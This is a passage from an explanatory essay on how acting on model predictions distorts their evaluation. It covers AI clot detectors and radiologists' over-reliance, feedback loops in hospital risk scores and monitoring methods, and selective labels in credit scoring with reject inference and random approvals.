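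Evaluators can avoid the problem by having radiologists read the scans without the AI output, as *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* did at three centres. The choice of reference can also change the conclusion. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI trained on a public collection of labelled images. AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against that collection's labels. Accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be chance, when measured against the judgments of an independent panel of one radiologist and two trainees. The second comparison used only 27 images, because the panel considered the other 23 indeterminate. The panel's members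 had often disagreed before they conferred, so an independent standard can be unreliable too.

### Learning or over-reliance

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations for why radiologists rejected fewer flags. Radiologists may have learned from their patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right. Or they may have come to rely on the detector too much and stopped checking, which psychologists call automation bias. The researchers add that hospitals have an interest in radiologists agreeing with the detector, whether or not it is warranted, because a missed clot can lead to a lawsuit.

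The right interpretation depends on how many of the flags were real clots. If that number stayed the same from year to year, radiologists must have made at least as many errors as the table shows.

| Real clots per 1,000 flags | Minimum errors with 300 flags rejected | Minimum errors with 120 flags rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | none | 180 false flags accepted |
| 800 | 100 clots rejected | 80 false flags accepted |
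| 880 | 180 clots rejected | none |

If there were 880 real clots, learning alone could explain the fall in disagreement. If there were 700, radiologists could have been right every time in the first year, and their later agreement with the detector would include at least 180 mistakes. If there were 800, radiologists would have wrongly rejected some of the detector's flags in the first year and wrongly accepted others later.

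Hospitals keep the images, so the share of flags that are real can still be measured. Radiologists who see neither the flag nor the original report could re-read a random sample of flagged scans from each year. If about 80% of flags are real, 500 re-readings would give that share to within 3.5 points, leaving aside the readers' own errors. If radiologists had been learning, they would have rejected fewer real clots over time while still rejecting false flags. If they had become over-reliant, they would have rejected fewer false flags as well. The sample has to include flags that radiologists accepted, because over-reliance would show up as mistaken agreement. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues re-examined only the disagreements, which was reasonable for comparing a detector with reports written without it.

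The health system could also run the detector on the 54,150 scans from before the rollout. This would show how often radiologists working alone had disagreed with it, and so whether the first year's 30% was already unusual. It would not show how well the same radiologists would do without the detector today, since their unaided skill may have changed. Records of bleeding would also be useful, because blood thinners can cause bleeding and patients without a clot take that risk with no benefit.

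Re-reading scans can provide a diagnosis that nobody made at the time, but it cannot show how a patient would have fared under a different treatment decision. To learn whether treating the smallest clots helps, a hospital would still need patients whose doctors left them untreated.

### An older source of uniformity

Doctors had standard advice long before AI, and they often ignored it. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, studied a guideline for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke fivefold. Blood thinners prevent about two-thirds of these strokes but more than double the risk of major bleeding. The guideline recommends them for patients who score two or more on CHADS2, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke.

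The study covers about 113,000 newly diagnosed patients and 5,800 doctors in the US Veterans Health Administration from 2002 to 2013. Doctors are counted as having adopted the guideline once they first mention the score in their notes. Before that, they treated about half of their patients, largely regardless of score. Afterwards, the share treated fell by about 5 percentage points among low-risk patients and rose by under 2 points among high-risk patients, though the rise could be due to chance. Doctors who knew the score still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases, and few doctors reached 80% adherence. *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* reports a similar pattern in Sweden, where adherence to 63 medication guidelines was 54.4% among patients without a doctor in the family.

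The clot detector seems to have changed behaviour more than the guideline did, possibly because its alert appears on the scan, whereas a doctor has to remember the guideline and work out the score. But the two cases are only loosely comparable, because the alert concerns what is in an image and the guideline what to do about a risk.

About half of the patients at every level of risk were treated, so the veterans' records had plenty of variation in treatment. But Abaluck and colleagues did not rely on the records to estimate the drug's effect, because confounding was likely. Doctors say they hesitate to give blood thinners to old and frail patients. Instead, the researchers used eight randomised trials to estimate how the benefit varied with patients' characteristics. They checked the method by using seven trials to predict the results of the eighth, then applied the estimates to the veterans.

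By this measure, doctors had distributed the drug about as well as a random rule would have. Abaluck and colleagues conclude in the latest version of the paper that measurable differences in benefit did not justify most departures from the guideline. They estimate that stricter adherence could prevent 24% more strokes. Both results assume that effects in the trials carry over to the veterans, and that doctors were not responding to some difference in benefit that the trial data missed. To check the second assumption, the researchers added measures of patients' risk of falling, risk of bleeding and likelihood of taking their medicine, and found that these explained very little of who got the drug.

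## Hospital risk scores that change the outcomes they are checked against

Hospitals can have old CT scans re-read, but risk scores are harder to check. They predict events such as septic shock, readmission or death, and hospitals use them to prevent those events. If staff prevent the event, nobody can tell from the outcome whether the prediction was right. A performative effect is a change in outcomes caused by acting on a prediction.

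### A correct warning that looks like a false alarm

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical score that predicts whether a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will develop septic shock within six hours. In septic shock, blood pressure falls dangerously low. In the example, the score flags a patient on a general ward, staff quickly give fluids and hydrocortisone, a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure holds. The patient's record now shows a high score and no septic shock, just as it would after a false alarm.

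Evaluators usually compare predicted risks with observed outcomes without accounting for treatment, so the better the treatment works, the more the score seems to overestimate risk. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this error for a model whose true accuracy never changed. When the share of patients receiving the treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the model's apparent sensitivity (the share of events it flags) was off by about 40%, and the apparent share of its alerts that were correct was off by about 65%.

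A hospital that sees such figures may abandon a useful score, or it may retrain the model on recent records, which can be worse. Suppose a hypothetical hospital has 2,000 sepsis patients a year, and half have high blood lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. The score flags every patient with high lactate, and staff treat them all early, which prevents nine out of ten cases of shock.

| Patients | Number | Shock before the score | Shock with the score in use | Risk according to the retrained model |
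|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate | 1,000 | 400 | 40 | 4% |
| Normal lactate | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 5% |

The retrained model rates patients with high lactate as slightly safer than the rest. If the hospital switched to it and staff relied on its alerts, 400 of these patients would again go into shock. The error is smaller with less extreme numbers. If staff acted on half of the alerts and treatment worked half the time, the recorded risk would fall only from 40% to 30%, and high lactate would still count as a danger sign.

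Giving the model data on who received early treatment would not help here, because every patient with high lactate got it and nobody else did. This failure of overlap makes it impossible to separate the danger of high lactate from the benefit of the treatment using the records.

### Repeated retraining

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, a risk score reflects this, and doctors take patients off the drug. Analysts then fit a new score to prescriptions recorded before the doctors intervened and admissions recorded afterwards. Many patients listed as taking the drug had stopped by then, so the new score underestimates its danger. Similarly, flu vaccination can look unnecessary because risk is low in a vaccinated population.

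They also work out what happens when a hospital keeps replacing its score with one trained on the latest records. Each new prediction depends on the previous one:

new predicted risk = h(old predicted risk)

Here h falls as the old prediction rises, because a higher score leads to more treatment and therefore fewer events. Suppose staff in the invented hospital treat only patients whose predicted risk exceeds 20%. The predicted risk for patients with high lactate then alternates between 40% and 4% for as long as the hospital keeps retraining the model, and these patients go without early treatment in every other period.

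If staff respond more gradually, the predictions can settle. Suppose the share of shocks that staff prevent is twice the predicted risk, so that h(r) = 0.4 × (1 − 2r). Successive predictions are 40%, 8%, 34% and 13%, and eventually approach 22%. At that point the score correctly predicts the risk that remains after staff act on it. Liley and colleagues prove that the predictions keep swinging if h is too steep, which here means that one extra percentage point of predicted risk leads staff to cut the actual risk by a percentage point or more.

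Even when the predictions settle, patients may not get the best available care. In the example, 22% of patients with high lactate then go into shock, although staff kept the rate to 8% when the prediction was 40%. Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting the model can make its measured performance worse, so a hospital might reject a real improvement.

Their analysis assumes that analysts discard older records and that everyone gets the score. Analysts can avoid the problem by keeping the older data, modelling the treatment explicitly or withholding the score from a random group. The problem also does not arise if nobody acts on the predictions.

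### Predictions of death that confirm themselves

A risk score can also help make its own prediction come true, when a bad prognosis leads doctors to give less treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only above 10%, so the patient goes without it and dies. After enough such cases, a retrained model puts the chance of survival at 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital cannot find this out from patients who never receive it.

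Tests that predict whether an unconscious patient will recover carry the same risk. If doctors withdraw life support because of a poor prognosis, the patient dies whether or not the prognosis was correct. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* discusses this problem for tests based on continuous recordings of brain activity. Such recordings, paired with outcomes, are appealing training data for a better algorithm, but they include the old test's mistakes, labelled as correct predictions.

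A harmful score can even seem to become more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer. It treats only those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours generally die sooner, so the model predicts shorter survival for them. But these tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

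Suppose, as a made-up example, that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive with it and 20% without. Accuracy is often measured by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. If the two groups are equally large, a model that ranks patients with slow-growing tumours higher has an AUC of 0.60 when everyone is treated and 0.71 when only those patients are. The AUC rises because withholding radiotherapy leads to 20 more deaths per 100 patients with fast-growing tumours.

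A rise in AUC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on what doctors did before. If a hospital used to treat nobody and now treats high-risk patients, a fall suggests that the treatment is preventing events and a rise suggests that it is causing them. If the hospital used to treat everybody and now treats only high-risk patients, these interpretations are reversed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a deliberately simple setting, where patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic and were all treated the same way beforehand, so the result may not hold in ordinary wards.

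They prove a similar result about calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the event. In the same setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts acting on it has not changed outcomes. Either no patient's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients on whom treatment has no effect.

### A simulation of 130,000 intensive care patients

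*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023) estimates how large these effects might be. It uses the records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate what would have happened if doctors had acted on predictions. The three scenarios are retraining a model, building a new model after another is already in use, and running two models at once.

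In the retraining scenario, the researchers divided the Boston data into ten periods. They trained a model to predict death, simulated doctors using it in the next period by changing some recorded deaths to survivals, and then retrained it. They set the alert threshold so that the model flagged 90% of deaths. After one retraining, specificity, the share of survivors without an alert, fell by between 9% and 39% in relative terms. In the largest drop, from 0.44 to 0.27, false alarms rose from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors.

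In the second scenario, a model that predicts acute kidney injury was already in use when the researchers built a model that predicts death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours, so preventing the injury might have prevented the death. The simulation changed 18 of these deaths to survivals at an assumed success rate of 5%, and 185 at 50%. Specificity fell by 8% to 15%. Excluding the affected patients, or marking them in the data, helped somewhat at low success rates but hardly at all at high ones.

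When both models were in use, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Part of that loss follows from how effective accuracy was defined. Once doctors had acted on one model's prediction, the simulation counted the other model's prediction as out of date because it described the patient's condition before they acted.

Vaid and colleagues assumed fixed rates between 0 and 75% instead of measuring how often doctors follow such predictions or how often this helps. In the first two scenarios, the rate was the share of correct warnings where doctors acted and prevented the event. In the scenario with two simultaneous models, it was the share where doctors acted, whether or not this helped.

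Surprisingly, the 39% loss occurred at 5%, the lowest rate above zero. Averaged over all rounds of retraining, a rate ten times as high increased the loss only from 20% to 31%. One reason may be that the simulation also turned 1% of survivors who had correctly received low scores into deaths, on the assumption that staff sometimes pay too little attention to such patients. If 10% of patients die, then at the 5% rate about 4.5 deaths per 1,000 patients become survivals and about 4 survivals become deaths, so nearly half of the altered records would reflect assumed harm.

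### What live deployments show so far

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) report in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that the sepsis warning system TREWS led clinicians to order antibiotics more often and sooner, and that one evaluation found it reduced deaths and organ failure. But Balcarcel and colleagues note that few intensive care models have improved patients' outcomes. If a score doesn't change outcomes, it doesn't distort the records used to check it.

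Colacci, Adam and colleagues, in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, tested the prediction about retraining more directly. Their hospital, St. Michael's in Toronto, has used a model called CHARTwatch since October 2020 to warn of patients deteriorating on medical wards. They followed 100 consecutive alerts, surveyed clinicians as the alerts arrived and reviewed the charts. They estimated that alerts prevented deterioration in roughly 10% of cases. With only 100 alerts, the estimate has a margin of error of at least 6 percentage points, and it depends on judgments about what would have happened without the alert.

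The Toronto researchers then used these values to model retraining. Each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2%, though the losses added up. In the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, one retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74, even though only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death. The Toronto results therefore suggest an effect in the same direction but much smaller. The two studies predict different outcomes in different patients, which may explain part of the gap, as may the assumption about neglect. The Toronto loss was also modelled, not measured in a retrained system on the wards.

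In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) tracked two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center without retraining them. One predicted readmissions, mainly to compare quality of care. In the last of four years, readmissions may have begun to fall relative to the model's predictions. This could mean that care had improved or that the model had become miscalibrated.

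The other model warned clinicians about suicide risk. In its first year, there was one true case for every 19 flagged patients, and after February 2021 there was one for every 136. The drop came from applying the model to a much broader group of patients. In the original group, there was still one for every 22. That is no sign of rapid decay, but Davis and colleagues did not separate the effect of acting on the warnings from the effects of other changes.

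### Six ways to monitor a score

A hospital could monitor a risk score by continuing to compare its predictions with outcomes. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, test this approach against six alternatives. Their example is a score that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. After seeing the score, clinicians decide whether to book an early follow-up appointment.

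The simple comparison can make a model look worse or better than it is. If appointments go mostly to high-risk patients and prevent readmissions, then as soon as the score is in use, a smaller share of alerts are followed by readmission, and the monitor may raise an alarm about a good model. Patients without an appointment are mostly low-risk, so the model's low-risk predictions look more reliable than they are, which can hide a real decline in accuracy.

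The alternatives monitor one of three things, using either ordinary records or data from patients whose treatment was left to chance.

| What the hospital monitors | Assumptions with ordinary records | Assumptions with random treatment |
|---|---|---|
| How often predictions are right on average | Overlap and no hidden confounding | Overlap, which randomisation provides |
| How often they are right in chosen subgroups | The same, but the hospital can give less weight to subgroups with poor overlap | Overlap, which randomisation provides |
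| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any chosen subgroup | No hidden confounding | None |

If a hospital uses ordinary records to monitor how often predictions are right, analysts also need a preliminary period after launch to estimate the propensities, meaning each patient's probability of being treated. An average across all patients is easy to understand but slow to reveal a decline in accuracy that affects only some of them. Monitoring subgroups helps if the hospital picks the right ones, but the hospital needs more data beforehand and must correct for running many tests.

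In the simulations, Feng and colleagues introduced a decay after 500 patients and varied its size, which patients it affected and whether those patients had an appointment. Checking for overly extreme predictions was consistently the most powerful of the methods that allow for treatment. It can also raise an alarm over a very small group, or over a model badly calibrated from the start. The simple comparison was fastest when the decay affected everyone, because the share of correct alerts had already dropped at launch, but it was among the slowest in some other cases.

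Random treatment sped up detection when the decay affected patients with an appointment, who were otherwise rare, but slowed detection when it affected patients without one.

### When nobody at high risk goes untreated

Another option is to monitor only untreated patients, since no treatment has altered their outcomes. Feng and colleagues (2022) show that this gives valid results for calibration under either of two conditions. The first is that treated and untreated patients with the same score and recorded facts would have fared equally well without treatment. The second allows the two groups to differ in unrecorded ways, as long as the difference stays constant over time. This difference would change if clinicians began to distrust the score and relied more on their own impressions. When the researchers simulated such a change at the moment the model decayed, the chance of detecting the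 decay fell by 30%.

They also applied the method to a model that predicts nausea after anaesthesia, using past records from 2,434 surgical patients. The method raised an alarm in late 2020 and dated the shift to about May of that year. Possible causes included new prescribing habits, a different mix of patients during the pandemic and the virus itself.

Neither condition requires overlap to avoid false alarms, but a monitor cannot detect decay among patients who are always treated. Feng and colleagues simulated clinicians who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost no one below it. When the model decayed mainly among high-risk patients, the monitor took much longer to detect the decay than when clinicians ignored the score.

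Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a year with a predicted risk of 40%, but their true risk without treatment has dropped to 25%. If half go untreated, the hospital can estimate that risk to within about 4 percentage points and will notice the error. If staff treat 98%, only 20 patients go untreated and the margin grows to about 19 points, so the 15-point gap could easily be chance. The model may still look well calibrated among the thousands of low-risk patients who go untreated. The 2023 paper adds that overlap is more likely to fail when the model is more accurate.

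Ansari and colleagues offer a way around this that does not require untreated high-risk patients after launch. It adds the events that treatment prevented back into the count:

corrected event rate among flagged patients = observed rate − (effect of the score on the overall event rate) / (share flagged)

In the hypothetical sepsis example, the score flagged half of the patients, and its use lowered the overall rate of shock from 22.5% to 4.5%, a drop of 18 percentage points. Because the whole drop occurred among flagged patients, their own rate fell by 18/0.5 = 36 points. Adding that to their observed rate of 4% gives 40%, their true risk without early treatment.

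The hospital can calculate this only if it knows how well the treatment works, which it would have to estimate from older records or a trial. Ansari and colleagues argue that a treatment's effect often stays the same, so one estimate may be enough. If the effect changes, the correction will be wrong, and the hospital will again need comparable untreated patients to find out.

Complete adherence is an extreme case. Clinicians in Toronto disagreed with 34 of the 100 CHARTwatch alerts, and their agreement was associated with what they did next, so some flagged patients probably received no extra care. A monitor could use those patients for comparison, but clinicians may have not given them extra care because they looked healthier than their scores implied.

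## Lenders who never see how rejected applicants would have repaid

A lender finds out whether an applicant would have repaid only if it grants the loan, whereas a hospital usually finds out what happened to a patient whether or not staff acted on the risk score. Researchers call outcomes "selective labels" when they are recorded only for cases given one of the possible decisions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives bail as another example, since a court learns whether a defendant misbehaves before trial only if it releases them.

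Most lenders use a scorecard, a model that predicts the probability of default from the details of an application. To test a new scorecard, a lender compares its predictions with the outcomes of past loans, all of which went to people the old scorecard or a loan officer had approved. Even unlimited records of these loans may not show which of two models is better. Mansouri's *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives an example that is easily adapted to lending. Suppose all applicants look alike on paper, the lender approves a quarter of them, and half of those default. One model predicts that everybody will repay and another that everybody will default. Each is wrong for half of the approved applicants. If all the rejected applicants would have repaid, the first model is wrong for 12.5% of all applicants and the second for 87.5%. If they would all have defaulted, these error rates are reversed.

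Some automated decisions don't have this problem. A program that declines to buy an asset can keep tracking its price, and *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) uses this to measure how rejected trades would have turned out. A lender can't do the same for a rejected applicant, because a loan that was never made has no repayment record.

### Cut-offs and exceptions

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) examines the 2014 applications to Lending Club, an American online lender that publishes data on the people it turns down. Lending Club received 1,839,397 applications and funded 223,102. The lowest credit score among the funded loans was 662, and 66% of the declined applications scored below that. These million or so applicants had zero probability of being funded (their propensity), so there is no overlap between them and the funded borrowers, and no weighting of the funded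 loans can show how they would have repaid.

Loan officers who make exceptions restore some overlap, but like doctors who override advice, they usually have reasons that the file doesn't record. If an officer approves applicants below the cut-off only when they have just started steady jobs, their repayments will make everyone below the cut-off look safer than they are. Rejecting applicants above the cut-off for unrecorded reasons causes the same kind of confounding. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) mentions that staff may reject applicants with good scores because of a County Court Judgment, a British court order over an unpaid debt.

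Overlap between accepted and rejected applicants can be poor even without a strict cut-off. Bücker also studied a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, including 63.4% from existing customers but only 6.5% from new ones. To make the accepted applications represent all 9,780, an analyst would have to give one of them a weight of 307. With this weighting, the 4,000 loans carry about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones.

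### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders have long tried to fill the gap with reject inference, guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid and using the guesses as data. The crudest version counts all of them as defaulters. Another trains a model on accepted applicants and labels a rejected applicant a defaulter if the predicted risk exceeds a threshold. Parcelling sorts rejected applicants into bands of predicted risk and assigns defaults at random within each band, at a rate the lender can raise if it suspects that rejected applicants are riskier than predicted. A related method, reweighting, gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones, without guessing how any rejected individual would have repaid.

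None of these methods adds an observation of a rejected applicant repaying or defaulting. The guesses come from a model of accepted applicants or from the lender's opinion. Reject inference can still help if accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded facts behave alike, but the lender cannot confirm this from its records. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some researchers attribute any benefit to chance, while others see moderate improvements.

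A more ambitious approach tries to estimate how far acceptance depended on signs of creditworthiness that nobody recorded. It needs a shadow variable, which is a recorded characteristic that predicts repayment but had no influence of its own on the bank's decision, once the analyst accounts for the other characteristics and the outcome. Bücker proves that a bank's application form cannot contain one if the bank accepts people according to its best prediction of default. That prediction uses every characteristic that helps to predict default, so each of them influences acceptance.

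The German data fit this argument. An earlier analysis co-written by Bücker used months at the current address as its shadow variable. This had almost no influence on acceptance, but it also barely predicted repayment, with a measured strength of 0.33 against a conventional minimum of 10. Of the 13 characteristics, only the credit bureau score passed that minimum, and it was also one of the strongest influences on acceptance. Because the shadow variable predicted repayment so weakly, the data were compatible with almost any degree of hidden selection. A good risk's odds of acceptance could have been 1.6 times or 630,000 times those of an otherwise identical bad risk.

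Better scorecards do not help with this. The more completely a model uses the available information, the less remains for this kind of correction.

### Monedo's random approvals

A lender can also lend to some of the applicants it would normally reject and see how they repay. Monedo, a German online lender, gave small loans to 1,967 applicants in Spain without scoring them first. Kozodoi and colleagues compared this random sample with 39,579 applicants the scorecard had accepted, and they also had the applications of 18,047 people it had rejected. Of the accepted applicants, 39% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 66% of the random sample.

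The random sample evidently has a different mix of applicants from the rest of the file. Accepted applicants make up 69% of the scored applications, so even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the overall default rate would be only 58%. The paper puts Monedo's historical acceptance rate at 20–40%, which suggests the file leaves out many rejections. At those acceptance rates, an overall default rate of 66% would mean that 73% to 84% of rejected applicants would have defaulted.

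Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) had already used these data in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, when the lender was still called Kreditech. They trained a scorecard on accepted applicants and tested it on other accepted applicants and on the random sample.

| Measure | Accepted applicants | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.730 | 0.801 |
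| Brier score, the average squared error of the predictions (lower is better) | 0.183 | 0.209 |
| Share of good loans among the 30% rated safest | 84.4% | 79.4% |

A lender that relied on the first column would expect 16% of its new loans to go bad, but 21% would. Selection can also make a scorecard look worse. The AUC, which measures how well the model ranks people by risk, was lower among accepted applicants, probably because the old scorecard had already removed the applicants who were easiest to recognise as bad risks.

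Tests on accepted applicants also did little to help choose between models. When versions of the scorecard with different settings were ranked on accepted applicants and on the random sample, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.01. Some of this may be noise, since the versions were similar and the random sample was small. But the tests also missed a large difference. Counting every rejected applicant as a defaulter raised the AUC slightly on accepted applicants, from 0.730 to 0.733, but lowered it from 0.801 to 0.680 on the random sample.

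The 2019 paper offers a partial substitute for lending at random. This measure checks whether a new model would drop more known defaulters than known good customers from the approvals when rejected applicants compete for the same places. Model rankings on this measure had a correlation of 0.41 with rankings on the random sample.

### What better guesses were worth

In the 2024 study, Kozodoi and colleagues used the random sample to test nine corrections for the missing outcomes. Only four ranked higher on average than ignoring rejected applicants altogether. The best was their own version of reject inference. It sets aside the rejected applicants who are most and least like the accepted ones, then labels only those whose outcomes a simple model can predict with high confidence. Averaged over acceptance rates of 20% to 40%, this method lowered the default rate among the safest applicants from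 23.9% to 22.1%, or 18 fewer defaults per 1,000 loans.

The paper's standard errors of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points understate the uncertainty in this gain, because they come from 100 trials that all reused the same 1,967 random loans. The safest 30% of that sample is about 590 loans, which gives a margin of error of about 3.4 points on each scorecard's default rate. The difference between the two scorecards can be measured more precisely, because they pick many of the same people, but a different random sample could still have produced a noticeably larger or smaller gain.

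Guessing rejected applicants' outcomes worked much better for evaluating a scorecard than for training one. The researchers' method, Bayesian evaluation, keeps the real outcomes of accepted applicants and draws random outcomes for rejected ones, using the default probabilities that an existing scorecard assigns. It then calculates the new scorecard's accuracy on everyone, repeats this with fresh draws and averages the results. Compared with ignoring rejected applicants, this reduced the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011. The error in the estimated default rate among approved applicants fell from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

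The method still adds no information about rejected applicants. It works if the existing scorecard is roughly right about them, as it was at Monedo, but only the random loans made it possible to check that.

Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that a lender using Bayesian evaluation to choose its acceptance rate would improve its profit by about 8%, or $29.27 per loan. The estimate assumes an average loan of $375, interest of 17.33% and a loss of half the amount owed on default. But $29.27 is 7.8% of $375, so the 8% appears to be a share of the amount lent, not of profit. The $29.27 also exceeds the paper's own maximum of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 per loan. Even at $21, better evaluation would be worth far more than reject inference, which added $2.97 per loan.

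### The price of a random approval

The same model gives the cost of a random loan:

profit per loan = A × (1 + i) × (1 − p × L) − A

Here A is the amount lent, i the interest, p the probability of default and L the share of the debt that the lender loses in a default. On the assumed terms, the lender breaks even when 29.5% of borrowers default.

| Borrower | Default rate | Profit per loan |
|---|---|---|
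| Among the safest 30%, according to the scorecard | 24% | $12 |
| Chosen at random | 66% | −$80 |
| Chosen at random from the other 70% | 84% | −$120 |

All 1,967 random loans together would have lost about $158,000. The result depends heavily on how much the lender recovers from defaulters. If the lender lost only 20% of what defaulters owed, a random loan would earn $7.

For this money, the lender learns the default rate among all applicants to within about 2 percentage points and the rate among the safest 30% to within 3 or 4 points. That is precise enough to detect that 21% of new loans will default, rather than the 16% predicted from past loans. If the lender uses these results to set a better acceptance rate and earns another $21 to $29 per loan, it recovers the cost of the experiment after 5,400 to 7,400 loans. If it gains only the $2.97 per loan from reject inference, it needs 53,000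 loans, more than the whole file contains. The results also go out of date, so the lender would have to repeat the experiment when the economy or its customers change.

Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) propose that lenders routinely approve a small fraction of the people they would otherwise reject. In their experiments on three real-world datasets, 2–5% was enough to diagnose how badly a lender's own decisions had distorted its data, at a cost close to zero. The approvals also improved the quality of rejections, but accuracy was highest without them, so a lender that tracked only accuracy would stop making them.

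A lender like the one in the table would approve 30,000 of 100,000 applicants and earn about $360,000. Lending to a random 2% of the other 70,000 would lose $168,000, nearly half of that profit. A large lender could use a much smaller percentage, because the precision of its estimates depends on the number of random loans and hardly at all on their share of applications.

### Marginal applicants in South Africa

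Random approvals cost less if the lender limits them to applicants it only narrowly rejects. For *Expanding Credit Access* (2010), Karlan and Zinman worked with a South African lender that encouraged its loan officers to approve randomly selected applicants from this marginal group. According to the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, the sample was 787 people the lender had rejected under its normal criteria. The sample excluded anyone a loan officer considered egregiously uncreditworthy.

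The loans carried interest of 200% a year, yet Karlan and Zinman found significant net benefits for borrowers across a wide range of outcomes. J-PAL's *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa* reports that borrowers felt more stress and that the loans were profitable, though substantially less so than loans to more creditworthy applicants.

The lender had been turning away profitable customers, which it could not have learned from its existing loans. At such high interest, a lender can absorb many defaults, so this experiment made money, whereas Monedo's probably lost money. But it restored overlap only among applicants the officers judged marginal, so the results cannot be extended to the people they screened out. The officers' judgement does not bias the comparison, because they made it before loans were randomly assigned.

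### Retraining on accepted applicants alone

Without random approvals, a lender that keeps retraining its scorecard on its own loans may never discover a mistake. If it could see every applicant's outcome, repeated retraining would, under certain conditions, settle on a stable model, meaning one that remains the best choice for the population that results from using it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can end arbitrarily far from that model.

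The proof uses a small example in which every applicant would repay. Nine out of ten applicants have x = −1, and the rest have x = 1. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which ranges from 0 to some limit B, and the lender approves an applicant if θ × x is at least 0. If the lender could see how everyone would repay, the best value would be θ = 0, because any higher value lowers the predicted repayment for the 90% with x = −1. The lender would then approve everybody.

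Suppose the lender starts with any θ above 0. It then approves only applicants with x = 1, and all of them repay. Retraining on these loans raises θ to B, because a higher θ predicts more repayment from people with x = 1 and the data contain nobody else. The lender keeps rejecting the other 90%, so it never learns that they would have repaid. B can be arbitrarily large, so the error has no upper limit.

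Nobody in the example changes their behaviour in response to the model, so selective labels alone cause the failure. The lender's evidence always confirms the lender's choice, whereas each failure of the hospital model that flipped between 40% and 4% at least produced new evidence.

The example is a constructed worst case. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a lender retrained its scorecard 500 times on a growing file of accepted applicants. The scorecard gradually improved, but its default rate among approved applicants was still on average 6 percentage points higher than that of a scorecard trained on everyone's outcomes. Tests on accepted applicants suggested a default rate of 1.4% when the true rate was 21%. Valdrighi and colleagues reduce the harm by setting bounds on how rejected applicants might have repaid and training for the worst case within those bounds.

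### Applicants whom every lender rejects

If other lenders approve some of the people a lender rejected, that lender can still learn how they repaid. Credit bureaus collect repayment records from many lenders and sell the data. However, these loans may have had different terms, and the other lenders may have had their own reasons for approving them.

This source of data depends on lenders disagreeing. Suppose that five lenders each reject half of the same 100,000 applicants. If they decide independently, about 3,100 people get five rejections. If all five use the same score and the same cut-off, 50,000 people do. In an algorithmic monoculture of this kind, the whole market would reject the same applicants, so no lender would have data on how they repay.

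Theoretical work on monoculture has mostly studied the quality of decisions. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan model two firms that hire in turn from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own evaluators. They prove that both firms may do best to choose the more accurate algorithm and still hire worse people overall than if both had used their own evaluators. The second firm gains little from reusing the same ranking, whereas a separate evaluation might have caught some of the first one's mistakes. The model does not cover later evaluation, but independent judgements would also have produced more varied outcomes to learn from.

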